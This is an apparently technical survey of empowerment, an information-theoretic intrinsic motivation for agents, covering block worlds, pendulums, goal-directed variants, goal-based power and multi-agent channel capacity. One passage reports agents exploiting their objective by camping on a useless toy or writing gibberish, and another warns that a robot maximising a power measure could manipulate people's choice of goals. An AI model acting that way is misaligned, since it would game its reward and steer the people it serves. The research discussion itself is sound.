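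With twelve actions and a horizon of 15 steps, an agent has about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the program tried 1,000 at random for each state and counted the different locations where they ended. Sampling also helped agents leave local peaks, because random errors in the scores sometimes made a worse neighbouring state look better.

The researchers then gave the same controller three different bodies. A flying agent dug out the middle of its small world and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases. A third agent, which could not climb, mostly stood still because it could not get out of any hole it dug. Its score still included all the places it could reach by digging, so it was preserving options it would never use, since using any of them would make it lose most of the others. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed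 variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only states from which the agent could return.

In another test, a stream of lava divided the world, and any agent next to a lava block died. Within 50 turns, a typical agent had fetched a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It was given no goal of crossing and no penalty for dying, but death would have cut its empowerment to zero, and each step of building the bridge raised its empowerment a little. But the agents had a perfect model of their world, including how lava spreads, which an agent in an unfamiliar place would lack.

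### Balancing a pendulum

Tiomkin and colleagues' controller, which swung a pendulum upright with a weak motor, followed similar work from 2011. According to the survey by Salge and colleagues, Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone got a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance that year. They also applied their method to a simulated bicycle and to a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. The controller needs a model of the dynamics only around the path it takes, whereas traditional reinforcement learning has to learn values for the whole range of states.

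In the survey's example, which uses the greedy rule, the pendulum's empowerment sometimes falls on the way up. A moving pendulum can't stay where it is, so it has to move on even when every state it can reach next has lower empowerment. In a maze, where the agent can stay put, the same rule would leave it at the first local peak in empowerment it reached.

The pendulum's behaviour depends on both the power budget and the length of the time step, and some settings make it swing back and forth indefinitely. With a large budget it rests at the bottom, because a strong motor can move it from there to every position without careful balancing.

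### When every state scores the same

Past a certain point, lengthening the horizon or adding sensors removes the differences in empowerment that the agent uses to choose between states.

With a horizon of 100 steps instead of five, the agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so each square scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to move. If the horizon stays at five steps but the sensor records every action the agent has taken, all 3,125 action sequences give different readings, and each square scores log₂ 3,125 = 11.61 bits. An agent walled into a single square would get the same score.

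Both cases follow from a limit on capacity, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible readings or of the number of action sequences. If every state reaches the same limit, they all get the same score. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who could take a meaningful part only through limited human fighters. A horizon that is too short also hides differences between states, and the survey offers no general rule for finding a useful setting in between.

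### A toy and a notebook

Suppose an agent finds a dial with 64 settings that isn't connected to anything. If the agent can see the setting, the dial gives it 6 bits of empowerment in a single step, more than the best square in the maze gives it in five steps, so it has no reason to leave. Belikov's research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people's attachment to computer games, which also offer reliable control over many outcomes.

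Agents that learn by transmitting as many bits as they can (effective empowerment) can also learn to produce noise. Suppose a robot writes one of 26 letters in a notebook at each step, and its reward is the learned estimate described earlier, log q − log π. The model can identify the letter with certainty from the page, so q is 1. If the robot chooses letters uniformly at random, π is 1/26 and each letter earns the robot log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. Sensible text would earn less on average, because some letters are much more likely than others. The robot therefore learns to fill the notebook with gibberish. For the same reason, an agent that can edit the pixels of an image tends to produce something like static. An agent that maximises potential empowerment would keep the notebook within reach but have no need to write in it.

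Belikov doubts that a change to the agent's reward could solve this, and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and a tired agent's movements would become weak and erratic, which would lower its empowerment. An agent that planned far enough ahead would have to leave its dial to find food. Other agents might also break the habit by disturbing the toy, but they might become toys themselves if they answered meaningless messages predictably.

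The energy limit is only a proposal. The agenda describes a predator–prey world for testing it but gives no results. One version of that world includes a controllable toy, and time spent on toys is one of the measurements. Even if the limit works as intended, the agenda predicts a cycle of foraging and play, so a well-fed agent could go back to the dial.

### Goals in cramped places

A maximiser also ignores any goal that lies in a low-empowerment state, such as a parcel at the end of a narrow passage. The obvious remedy is to add a reward for reaching the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, do this by restricting which probing distributions count. Let Q(s,a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence a from state s and then acts as well as possible. Goal-directed empowerment is

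max over p(a) of I(A;S'|s), with the average of Q(s,A) at least some chosen level.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm still works, with μQ(s,a) added to the exponent of each update. At μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment. As μ grows, the agent's behaviour approaches pure reward maximisation.

In grid-world tests of the method, the agent lost one point per step until it reached the goal. In one world, the goal was at the edge and the shortest route led through a tunnel. With a weight of μ = 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel's entrance, because going in would reduce its options and going round would take too long. At μ = 0.04, it went in and stopped one square past the entrance. At μ = 0.17, it reached the goal. No single weight suits every world. In another grid, an agent with μ = 6.7 still took a path that lost more points to avoid squares where it might slip, and it crossed those squares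 only with a higher weight.

Pursuing the goal also reduces the agent's options. In a third grid, the average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits when the agent ignored the goal and close to zero when it allowed itself only the best routes.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani also tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. One agent took the shortest path through a tunnel, and another took a longer, more open path around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the agent on the open path did no worse than the other and perhaps slightly better. The comparison counted only rewards received after the goal moved, so it left out any reward the detour would have lost if the goal had stayed put. The result is weak evidence that being prepared for a change justifies taking a longer path.

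For larger problems, Catenacci Volpi and Polani report that Felix Leibfried and colleagues combined reward with empowerment in 2019 for simulated ant-like and humanoid robots, and that performance improved early in learning. Researchers have therefore tested this remedy further than energy limits, but an agent can use it only if someone has specified a task.

### Places the agent hasn't tried

Empowerment gives an agent no direct reason to learn. If two places offer equal empowerment, the agent doesn't prefer the one it knows less about. If it already has plenty of influence where it is, ignorance of the rest of the world doesn't lower its empowerment.

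The agent may even avoid unfamiliar places. If a room has eight working switches that the agent has never tried, and its model treats their effects as random, the room scores zero, just as it would if the effects really were random. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent would do better in the long run to investigate and correct its model, but it can't tell real noise from lack of experience by the score alone.

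Empowerment is usually combined with a reward for curiosity or learning. The 2013 survey describes the two as complements because curiosity improves the agent's model, and empowerment uses the model to pick good states. The two rewards need careful balancing because novelty rewards tend to draw the agent towards random static.

### Options that nobody wants

The useless dial illustrates a more general objection, which is that capacity counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anyone would want it. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turned this objection into a formal result by comparing empowerment with a goal-based measure of power.

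That measure, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed, starts from a list of goals that someone might have. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. Their power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals on the list and the exponent ζ is at least 1. A higher ζ gives less credit for goals that the person attains only some of the time.

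Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that four quantities always stand in this order:

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ E.

E is closed-loop empowerment, measured over whole trajectories. I(A→ξ) is the information that flows from the person's actions A to the trajectory ξ under their actual behaviour. I(G;ξ) is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal G by watching the trajectory. B is a lower bound on E that follows from how well the person can attain their goals, and it rises with their power. For example, if there are two possible goals and the person can attain either one nine times in ten, B is 0.53 bits, so their empowerment is at least 0.53 bits.

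A person needs empowerment to be able to attain varied goals, but can have a great deal of it and still be unable to attain any of the goals in question. The proof uses a robot that chooses between two control panels for a human with four possible goals. The first panel has seven working toggles that affect nothing the human cares about, while the controls that lead to the goals don't work. On the second panel, only the goal controls work.

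Over three steps, the human can flip one of seven toggles or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the useful panel, they can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment therefore chooses the toggle panel, even though it lets the human reach none of the goals and the useful panel lets them reach any of them. With m toggles, N goals and T steps, the toggle panel scores T log₂(m + 1) bits and the useful panel scores log₂(NT + 1), so the gap can be arbitrarily large.

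The result also holds if only the final state counts, as in the founding papers. The toggles then score 6 bits and the useful panel 2.32. A selfish agent choosing a panel for itself would make the same choice, because the scores would be the same.

A defender of empowerment can reply that the toggles are worthless only because no goal on the list depends on them. Empowerment is meant for agents that don't yet know what they will need, and a toggle that is useless today may be useful later. If every possible final state counts as a goal, the goal-based measure equals ordinary empowerment in a deterministic world. Each reachable state then has C = 1 and every other state has C = 0, so both measures are the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

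This reply works less well in a noisy world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. The rank correlation between empowerment and B was 0.58, so the two put a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. Even in these favourable conditions, empowerment was a fair guide to goal-based power but could not replace it.

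The designer could also leave the toggles out of the sensor, which would reduce their score to zero. But the designer would then need to know in advance which outcomes matter, and much of empowerment's appeal was that nobody would have to specify them. The goal-based measure has a similar problem, since someone has to list the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the goal-based measure could manipulate the choice of goals, and they don't claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

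## What happens to an agent's channel when others share its environment?

A hall light has a switch at each end of the hall, and flipping either switch changes the light. Agent A stands at one switch and agent B at the other. The light is off at first, and each agent either flips its switch once or leaves it alone. B's flips affect A's channel exactly as bad wiring affected the unreliable lamp. A's empowerment is 1 bit if B never flips or always flips. If B flips at random, A's empowerment is 0.19 bits when B flips a quarter of the time and zero when B flips half the time.

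So what costs A its empowerment is B's unpredictability. B can flip its switch on every occasion without doing A any harm.

To calculate A's channel, one averages over what B might do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this for a human who shares an environment with a robot. In the present notation,

p(s'|s,a) = Σ π_B(b|s) p(s'|s,a,b),

where the sum runs over B's actions b, and π_B(b|s) is the probability that B takes action b in state s. The maximum over A's probing distribution is then the same as before, but the result depends on B's policy as well as on the state. A doctoral thesis from the Hertfordshire group, Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, points out an asymmetry here. B's behaviour during the step can change the capacity of A's channel, but A's own behaviour can't.

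*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates the noise in A's channel from B's probing distribution, the hypothetical actions used to measure B's own empowerment, rather than from B's actual behaviour. If B has a switch but never uses it, A keeps its full bit under the robot calculation but could have zero bits under this one, which counts B's ability to flip the switch at random as noise.

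### One shared outcome, or one each

When two agents share an environment, their perception–action loops both pass through its next state, R. Both agents' actions affect R, and whatever either agent senses afterwards comes from R. A sensor can't carry more information about the actions than R does, so any limit on how much information the actions can put into R also limits how much can reach the sensors.

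Information theory has two standard models for this. In a multiple-access channel, several senders share one output, as when two phones transmit to the same tower. The hall light is a multiple-access channel if both agents look at it. In an interference channel, each sender has its own output, but the other senders' signals also affect it. For example, when two people shower in the same building, each feels only their own water, but turning one tap changes the temperature of the other shower.

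*Multi-Agent Empowerment* uses the interference channel, on the grounds that each of its agents tries to control only its own future. For continuous actions, it splits the matrix of sensitivities into blocks, which separate the effect of each agent's pushes on its own future state from their effect on everyone else's. The effects of the other agents' pushes are added to A's sensor noise. In the simplest case, with one Gaussian action and one reading each, A's capacity changes from ½ log₂(1 + P/N) to

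½ log₂(1 + P/(N + g²P_B)),

where P and P_B are the two agents' power budgets, N is the variance of A's sensor noise, and g is the fraction of each of B's pushes that reaches A's sensor. With P = 15 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If B has a budget of 16 and half of each push gets through, B adds 4 to the noise variance and A's capacity falls to 1 bit.

The main theoretical work on coordination uses the multiple-access channel. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) reduces the two loops to the smallest model in which the agents' actions still interfere. It considers one step from a fixed starting state, so neither agent has a history to use. Both agents see the whole of R, and the environment has no memory. These restrictions are severe, but they make small cases exactly solvable.

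Four such cases show the main effects. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In the first column of outcomes, each agent has its own lamp. The hall light's state is the XOR of the two agents' actions. The committee has two members, A and B, who each vote no (0) or yes (1), and a coin toss settles any tie. Capdepuy and his co-authors call this the "totalistic" channel. In the last case, the same committee announces the number of yes votes instead of tossing a coin. This is usually called the adder channel, although the Hertfordshire papers call it the binary erasure channel.

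| A, B | Separate lamps | Hall light (XOR) | Committee (totalistic) | Vote count (adder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | both off | off | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | only B's on | on | coin toss | 1 |
| 1, 0 | only A's on | on | coin toss | 1 |
| 1, 1 | both on | off | yes | 2 |

### Knowing what the other agent did

Communication engineers describe a multiple-access channel by its capacity region, the set of rates at which the two senders can transmit at the same time. For a given pair of independent input distributions, the rates R_A and R_B must satisfy

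R_A ≤ I(A;R|B), R_B ≤ I(B;R|A), and R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R).

The limit on A's rate is I(A;R|B), the information that the outcome gives about A's action to someone who already knows B's. This makes sense for a phone tower, which can decode one phone's signal and then account for it when decoding the other. But an agent in the hall usually doesn't know what the agent at the other switch did, so the relevant quantity for it is I(A;R), which is never larger than I(A;R|B).

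The gap between the two has an exact size. The information that R and B together give about A can be split in two ways:

I(A;R,B) = I(A;B) + I(A;R|B) = I(A;R) + I(A;B|R).

If the agents act independently, I(A;B) is zero, which leaves

I(A;R|B) = I(A;R) + I(A;B|R).

The last term measures how strongly the outcome links two previously independent actions. With the hall light, if both agents flip at random, someone who sees the light on knows that exactly one of them flipped. Learning B's action then reveals A's, so I(A;B|R) is 1 bit. An informed observer gets 1 bit about A's action, while an uninformed one gets nothing. With separate lamps the term is zero, because each agent's lamp already fully reveals its action. For the committee, it is 0.12 bits, the difference between 0.31 for the informed observer and 0.19 for the uninformed one.

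Capdepuy distinguishes two ways an agent can benefit from information about the state of its channel. It can choose its action to suit the state, or it can interpret the result better afterwards. Suppose B flips the hall switch at random. If A sees B's choice first, it can decide whether the light ends up on. If A sees B's choice only afterwards, it can't, but it can still work out what effect it had from the light and B's switch together. A's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, although most people would say that A controls the light only in the first case.

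### Total capacity, joint capacity and a shared signal

Two quantities describe what the agents can do between them. Total capacity is the most information they can put into the outcome when they choose their actions independently:

C_total = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B;R).

Joint capacity allows any combination of actions to have any probability, so the agents may coordinate:

C_joint = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B;R).

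Joint capacity can't be lower than total capacity, because coordinated agents can still act independently. Joint capacity is also the empowerment of a single agent that performs both A's and B's actions.

Joint capacity is easier to compute than total capacity because the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works if each pair of actions counts as one action. Total capacity is harder because mixing two independent ways of acting can produce a coordinated one. For example, two agents who always vote no aren't coordinating, nor are two who always vote yes, but in an even mixture of these cases the votes vary and always match. The search for the best independent distributions therefore lacks the convexity that guarantees the ordinary algorithm will succeed. In 2004, Mohammad Rezaeian and Alex Grant published a version that updates one sender's distribution at a time. It can stall at a uniform starting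 point when equally good solutions lie in different directions, so Capdepuy started it with slightly random probabilities.

For the committee, the total capacity is 0.5 bits, because half of the decisions depend on the coin when both members vote at random. The joint capacity is 1 bit, because members who always vote the same way never need the coin and can produce either result.

They can only vote the same way if something tells them both which way to vote. Call this shared signal C. Capdepuy and colleagues asked whether such a signal lets the agents transmit more information of their own, and proved that it doesn't. What they measure is I(A,B;R|C), the information that the actions give the outcome beyond what the signal already contains. The argument has three steps:

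1. I(A,B;R|C) is an average, over the possible signals c, of the information transmitted when the signal is c.
2. Once c is fixed, the agents' remaining choices are independent, because the signal was the only link between them. The channel itself is the same for every c. So no signal allows more than the total capacity.
3. An average of numbers that are all at most C_total is also at most C_total. The agents can reach this limit by ignoring the signal.

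The extra information in the outcome comes from the signal, as a second equation makes clear:

I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C).

If a coin flip determines how both committee members vote, the committee's decision carries 1 bit about the coin and nothing more about the members, who only follow it. If one person held both votes, they would choose the signal themselves, so the full bit would count as their influence. It doesn't count as the influence of two separate agents, because the signal comes from outside them.

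### Three kinds of interference

A shared signal can still help an individual agent, by warning it what the other is about to do. Capdepuy and his co-authors sort channels into three classes according to what coordination achieves:

- A channel is non-interfering if the agents' actions affect separate parts of the outcome. Coordination is no use to either agent, and reduces the information they send because it reduces the variety of their actions.
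- It is weakly interfering if total and joint capacity are equal, but a shared signal allows the agents to divide that capacity in new ways.
- It is strongly interfering if joint capacity is higher than total capacity, so that the agents can reach the maximum only by coordinating.

The next table gives the capacities of the four example channels in bits. "B still" means that B always takes action 0, and "B random" means that it takes each action half the time.

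| Channel | A's capacity, B still | A's capacity, B random | Total capacity | Joint capacity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Non-interfering |
| Hall light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Weakly interfering |
| Committee | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1 | Strongly interfering |
| Vote count | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.585 | Strongly interfering |

The class names are a little misleading for an individual agent, because they describe what the agents can achieve together, and an agent can score low individually even when the total is high. The hall light interferes only "weakly", yet it is the only one of the four channels where a randomly acting B takes away all of A's empowerment. If both agents flip at random, the light's state carries 1 bit about the pair of actions (whether they were the same or different) and none about either action alone.

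The hall light is also the case where a shared signal helps most. Suppose a clock tells A to act freely on even minutes while B holds still, and tells them to swap on odd minutes. Each agent then has 1 bit half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. Without a signal, the best equal division gives each agent about 0.21 bits, when each flips the light about one time in eight. Capdepuy and colleagues call this turn-taking time-sharing, although selfish agents won't necessarily adopt it.

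In the committee, taking equal turns gives each member an average of 0.16 bits, less than the 0.19 each would have if both voted at random. A shared signal helps only with unequal divisions. For instance, if B votes no half the time on a signal that A can also see, and both vote freely the rest of the time, A averages 0.26 bits and B 0.09, which independent agents can't match. For the vote count, Capdepuy's numerical search found no division that required a shared signal, even though the joint capacity is higher.

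### Gaining more than the coordination costs

The amount of coordination between two agents is the mutual information between their actions, I(A;B). Coordinating by a certain number of bits can raise capacity by more than that number, as the vote count shows.

If A and B vote independently and at random, the counts 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, for a total of 1.5 bits. To reach the maximum of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, all three counts must be equally likely, so the votes have to match two thirds of the time:

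| A's vote, B's vote | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

This takes 0.082 bits of coordination but gains 0.085 bits. The 2012 paper reports the discrepancy without an explanation, but suggests that the shared information might somehow be used twice.

The arithmetic is clearer if the transmitted information is written as the variety of the action pairs minus the ambiguity that remains once the count is known:

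I(A,B;R) = H(A,B) − H(A,B|R).

Only a count of 1 is ambiguous, because it doesn't show who voted yes. Independent voters have 2 bits of variety and produce a count of 1 half the time, so the average ambiguity is 0.5 bits. Coordination reduces the variety by 0.082 bits, to 1.918, but it also makes a count of 1 less common, which reduces the ambiguity by 0.167 bits, to 0.333. The net gain is 0.167 − 0.082 = 0.085 bits. As this example shows, the reduction in ambiguity can be more than twice the loss of variety.

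The gain per bit of coordination is much larger when there is less coordination. If the votes match 52% of the time instead of 50%, the coordination is 0.0012 bits and the gain is 0.019, about 16 times as much. At 51%, the ratio is about 34. When the votes are nearly independent, halving the match rate's distance from 50% halves the gain but cuts the coordination to a quarter.

Communication theorists later showed that this effect is general. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*, considered two senders and a go-between that receives part of each sender's message and sends both of them a few bits of advice. They stated that in any finite channel whose joint capacity exceeds its total capacity, the ratio of extra capacity to bits of advice goes to infinity as the advice goes to zero. Their later paper, *The Unbounded Benefit of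 Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (2016), extends the result to any number of senders and adds a condition on which actions the senders use when they act independently. It lists the adder among the channels to which the result applies.

The go-between is essential because, according to *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014), senders who talk to each other directly can never gain more capacity than the number of bits they exchange. A go-between does better because it knows something about both messages and can steer the senders towards compatible signals. Two animals or robots that meet by chance seldom have a go-between.

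### Does coordination at most double capacity?

Capdepuy and colleagues also looked for the largest possible gain in channels with two actions for each agent and four outcomes. For each of the four pairs of actions, they allowed every outcome distribution whose probabilities are multiples of ¼, such as (½, ¼, ¼, 0). There are 35 such distributions, which gives 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. For each channel, they computed the total capacity, the joint capacity and the coordination needed to reach the joint capacity.

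In every case, the joint capacity was at most twice the total capacity. The committee reaches this limit, with a joint capacity of 1 bit and a total capacity of 0.5 bits. In most of the channels the gain was no more than the coordination, with a few exceptions such as the vote count. Searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes also found nothing above a doubling, and the researchers suggested that this might be a general limit. They noted a related 1987 theorem by Joy Thomas, which shows that feedback can at most double the capacity of a multiple-access channel with Gaussian noise.

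The limit doesn't hold for agents with many actions. Suppose A and B each have a dial with 15 positions. If the dials match, a screen shows that position, and otherwise it stays blank. Coordinated agents can produce all 16 results equally often, so the joint capacity is 4 bits. Independent agents can't get more than about 1.5 bits. If each uses all 15 positions at random, the dials match only one time in 15 and the screen is nearly always blank, which gives 0.61 bits. If both use only the same two positions at random, the dials match half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. Adding positions would raise the joint capacity indefinitely, while the capacity of independent agents would stay near 1.5 bits, so coordination can multiply capacity by any factor.

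A doubling may still be the true limit for the small channels in the main search, though Capdepuy tried to prove this and couldn't. Even so, the limit would apply only to agents with very few actions, and most agents have more than two.

### Two agents on a line

Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a row of tiles to see whether these classes also occur in something more like a physical world. Both agents move at the same time, and they can't occupy the same tile. An agent that walks into a stationary neighbour stays where it is, and so do two neighbours who walk into each other. If both head for the same empty tile, each has a 50% chance of getting it while the other stays put. Both agents see both positions afterwards.

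The researchers compared agents that had to step left or right with agents that could also stay where they were. The table gives the total capacity followed by the joint capacity, in bits:

| Starting position | Left or right | Left, right or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 / 2 | 2.92 / 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 / 2 | 3.17 / 3.17 |

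When each agent can only move left or right, the two never interfere in the technical sense, even though they can bump into each other. If they start side by side, with A on the left, the four pairs of actions lead to four different arrangements. If both go left or both go right, the pair shifts in that direction. If they walk apart, a gap opens, and if they walk into each other, both stay where they are. Anyone who sees the result can work out what both agents did, so a collision loses no information.

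Adding the option to stay gives the agents nine pairs of actions, but four of them leave touching agents where they were: both stay, A pushes while B stays, B pushes while A stays, or both push. So there are six possible arrangements. Coordinated agents can make all six equally likely, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Independent agents get 2.5 bits if each steps away half the time and splits the other half equally between staying and pushing. The extra action increases what the agents can do but also makes the channel strongly interfering.

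With one empty tile between them, if both agents head for it, the result is the same as if one had moved in and the other had stayed. This is the only redundant combination, so coordinated agents avoid it and use the other eight, which gives 3 bits. Independent agents can't rule it out unless one of them gives up a useful move. With two empty tiles between them, all nine combinations have different results, so coordination doesn't help.

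These figures are for the pair, but an individual agent's capacity depends on what its neighbour does. Suppose the agents are touching and each can take all three actions. If B always steps away, A can reach three distinguishable results, so its capacity is 1.58 bits. If B always stays put, A can only step away or stay where it is, which reduces its capacity to 1 bit. If B picks among its three actions at random, A's capacity is 1.18 bits. This falls to 1.10 bits if A's sensor reports only its own location, as in an interference channel, because A can no longer see whether B moved out of the way.

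So interference in this small world depends on distance, the available actions and the sensor. Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximise information to respond by coordinating or by moving to places where they don't interfere, but a single step from a fixed start can't show either. They also say it is unclear how far their results apply to less simplified situations. Over several steps, agents that need a shared signal would have to create it themselves and send it through the same environment that carries the effects of their actions, so any capacity they used for coordinating would be unavailable for anything else.

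## Where do selfish maximisers settle, and is it good for them?

Two selfish agents can each make the best choice available and still end up with less empowerment than a simple agreement would have given them both. Salge and colleagues sort the known outcomes into three kinds. In some cases, as in a zero-sum game, one agent can raise its empowerment only by lowering the other's. In others, selfish maximisation leaves everyone with high empowerment. In the rest, the agents' strategies converge on intricate arrangements that resemble Nash equilibria. They add that no formal classification exists yet. The three kinds also overlap, because agents can reach a Nash equilibrium whether their interests clash or coincide.

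Capdepuy put two agents with two actions each in an environment that switches between two states, and looked for Nash equilibria among their policies. In the competitive version, each state favours a different agent. At equilibrium, each agent consistently pushes the environment towards the state that favours it, and both have less empowerment than in other outcomes they could have reached.

Selfish agents can settle on a poor outcome even in the collaborative version, where the same state is good for both. The environment stays in the good state 80% of the time if both agents take action 0, half the time if both take action 1, and never if their actions differ. It leaves the bad state 80% of the time if both take action 1, and half the time otherwise. Capdepuy found four equilibria, which give each agent 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits of empowerment. In the best one, both agents take action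 0 in the good state and action 1 in the bad state. In the worst, they do the reverse, and neither can do better by switching alone. If one agent switched to action 0 in the good state, the environment would leave that state at once, and if one switched to action 1 in the bad state, the chance of leaving it would still be half.

In a larger test, two agents climbed a mountain with six levels. The top gives the most empowerment, because an agent there can climb down to any other level. An attempt to climb one level succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help from a partner just above. Capdepuy improved the two agents' policies in alternation, each for its own agent's benefit, and the search cycled. Typical stopping points gave each agent 0.66 or 1.10 bits, while a search that maximised the sum of the two usually reached 1.55 bits each. He couldn't tell whether selfishness,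 the search method or the one-step horizon caused the difference. The horizon could matter because helping a partner benefits the helper only later, beyond the single step it considers.

### A game over hypothetical actions

Capdepuy's agents choose how to behave, but calculating empowerment involves a simpler game. Each agent chooses a probing distribution over its actions, and its payoff is the mutual information between those actions and what it senses, with the other agent's actions as noise. Against a given rival distribution, an agent's best reply achieves the capacity of its resulting channel. At a Nash equilibrium, each agent's distribution is a best reply to the other's.

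The four small channels from the last section make this game easy to solve. Suppose A flips the hall switch with probability a, and B with probability b. A's payoff is then

h(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) − h(b),

where the first term is the uncertainty about the light and the second is the part that B causes. For the other channels, the same subtraction works with the appropriate outcomes. The table gives each agent's payoff in bits when both choose their two actions with equal probability, and its average payoff when they take turns to vary their actions.

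| Channel | Both vary their actions equally | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hall light (XOR) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vote count (adder) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Committee (totalistic) | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Equal probabilities are an equilibrium in all four channels, and the only one in every channel except the hall light. With separate lamps, this equilibrium gives each agent the most empowerment it could have. In the committee, it is better for both members than taking turns, because a member whose colleague always votes no is still subject to the coin toss.

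The vote count has a small dilemma that the table doesn't show. If A votes yes 28% of the time and B 72%, each gets 0.52 bits, slightly more than the 0.50 at equilibrium. The count is then usually 1, a count of 2 generally means that A has voted yes instead of its usual no, and a count of 0 generally means that B has voted no instead of its usual yes. But A could raise its own payoff to 0.58 bits by voting yes 45% of the time, which would cut B's to 0.44. B could gain in the same way, and if both keep adjusting their votes for their own benefit, they end up back at 0.50.

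### How the hall light goes dark for both

In the hall, flipping half the time is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. Whatever B does, flipping half the time gives A all the capacity that B's behaviour allows. If B flips half the time, that capacity is zero, so A loses nothing by doing the same. Both agents can reason this way, and if they do, each ends up with zero bits.

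Both agents would do better if each flipped one time in eight, which would give them 0.21 bits each. But either agent could then raise its own payoff to 0.46 bits by flipping half the time, which would leave the other with zero bits.

The hall light also has many other equilibria. Any pair of choices in which at least one agent flips half the time qualifies, including the one where A varies freely and B stands still. B then has no empowerment, but it can't gain any by changing its behaviour, because A's flipping already hides anything B might do. Turn-taking is therefore compatible with self-interest in the hall.

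A purely selfish agent has no reason to keep to the turn-taking arrangement either. Suppose A flips 45% of the time during its turn instead of exactly half. If B now starts flipping half the time, B gains 0.007 bits and A loses 0.993 bits, so a purely selfish B would do this.

### Do selfish agents coordinate of their own accord?

Capdepuy and colleagues expected empowerment-driven agents to coordinate spontaneously when they interfere with each other, because their information rates are highest when they coordinate or at least know something about each other's plans.

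The small channels give this expectation little support. With separate lamps, the agents have nothing to coordinate. An agent whose turn it is to rest would gain about 0.19 bits in the committee and 0.5 in the vote count by varying its actions. Turn-taking would make both agents better off than equal probabilities only in the hall, and it lasts there only while the resting agent is indifferent.

Coordination doubles the two-member committee's joint capacity, but the extra information comes from the shared signal, so neither member's own payoff includes it. An agent that follows the signal also helps its neighbour by being predictable, but a selfish agent doesn't count that benefit when deciding whether to follow.

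Whether the agents need to coordinate depends on how they calculate the noise they cause each other. The figure of zero influence in the hall example assumes that each agent might actually flip its switch at random. An empowerment maximiser doesn't need to do so, because it uses its probing distribution only to score states. If both agents stand still and each knows that the other will, both have 1 bit of potential influence without taking turns. The dilemma returns if they calculate the noise from what the other could do, or if they start flipping their switches.

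This test covers a single step from a fixed start, as the 2012 model did. Agents that meet repeatedly could in principle punish a neighbour that varies its actions out of turn. But the usual greedy maximiser recalculates everything from the current state at each step, so it cannot punish past conduct unless the environment keeps a record of it.

### Taking turns to water-fill

With continuous actions, an agent can't list its options and compare them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* finds the equilibrium with iterative water-filling, in which each agent repeatedly finds the best way to divide its power budget given the others' current choices. Each agent's probing distribution is Gaussian, with a covariance matrix that describes how strongly the agent varies its pushes in each direction and which pushes it varies together.

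The procedure starts from any set of distributions within the agents' budgets, and then goes like this:

1. Take one agent, n, and work out its effective noise, which is its sensor noise plus the disturbance that everyone else's hypothetical pushes cause at its sensor.
2. Water-fill agent n's budget against that noise. This is its best reply.
3. Move on to the next agent, using the distributions just updated.
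4. After a full round, compare each agent's distribution with its previous one. Stop if none has changed by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise start another round.

In symbols, the effective noise is

Σₙ = Zₙ + Σ Gₙₘ Sₘ Gₙₘᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the other agents m. Zₙ is the covariance of agent n's sensor noise, Sₘ is the covariance of agent m's pushes, and Gₙₘ is the matrix that converts agent m's pushes into movements of agent n's sensor. When the rounds stop, each agent's empowerment is the capacity of its own channel against this noise.

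Each agent adds up the disturbance from all the others, so the computation in a round grows with the square of the number of agents. With 125 agents, a round includes 125 × 124 = 15,500 pairwise disturbances. Water-filling for one agent takes the same amount of computation whatever the group's size. When agents are spread out, most of the disturbances come from agents too far away to matter, so a program could skip them.

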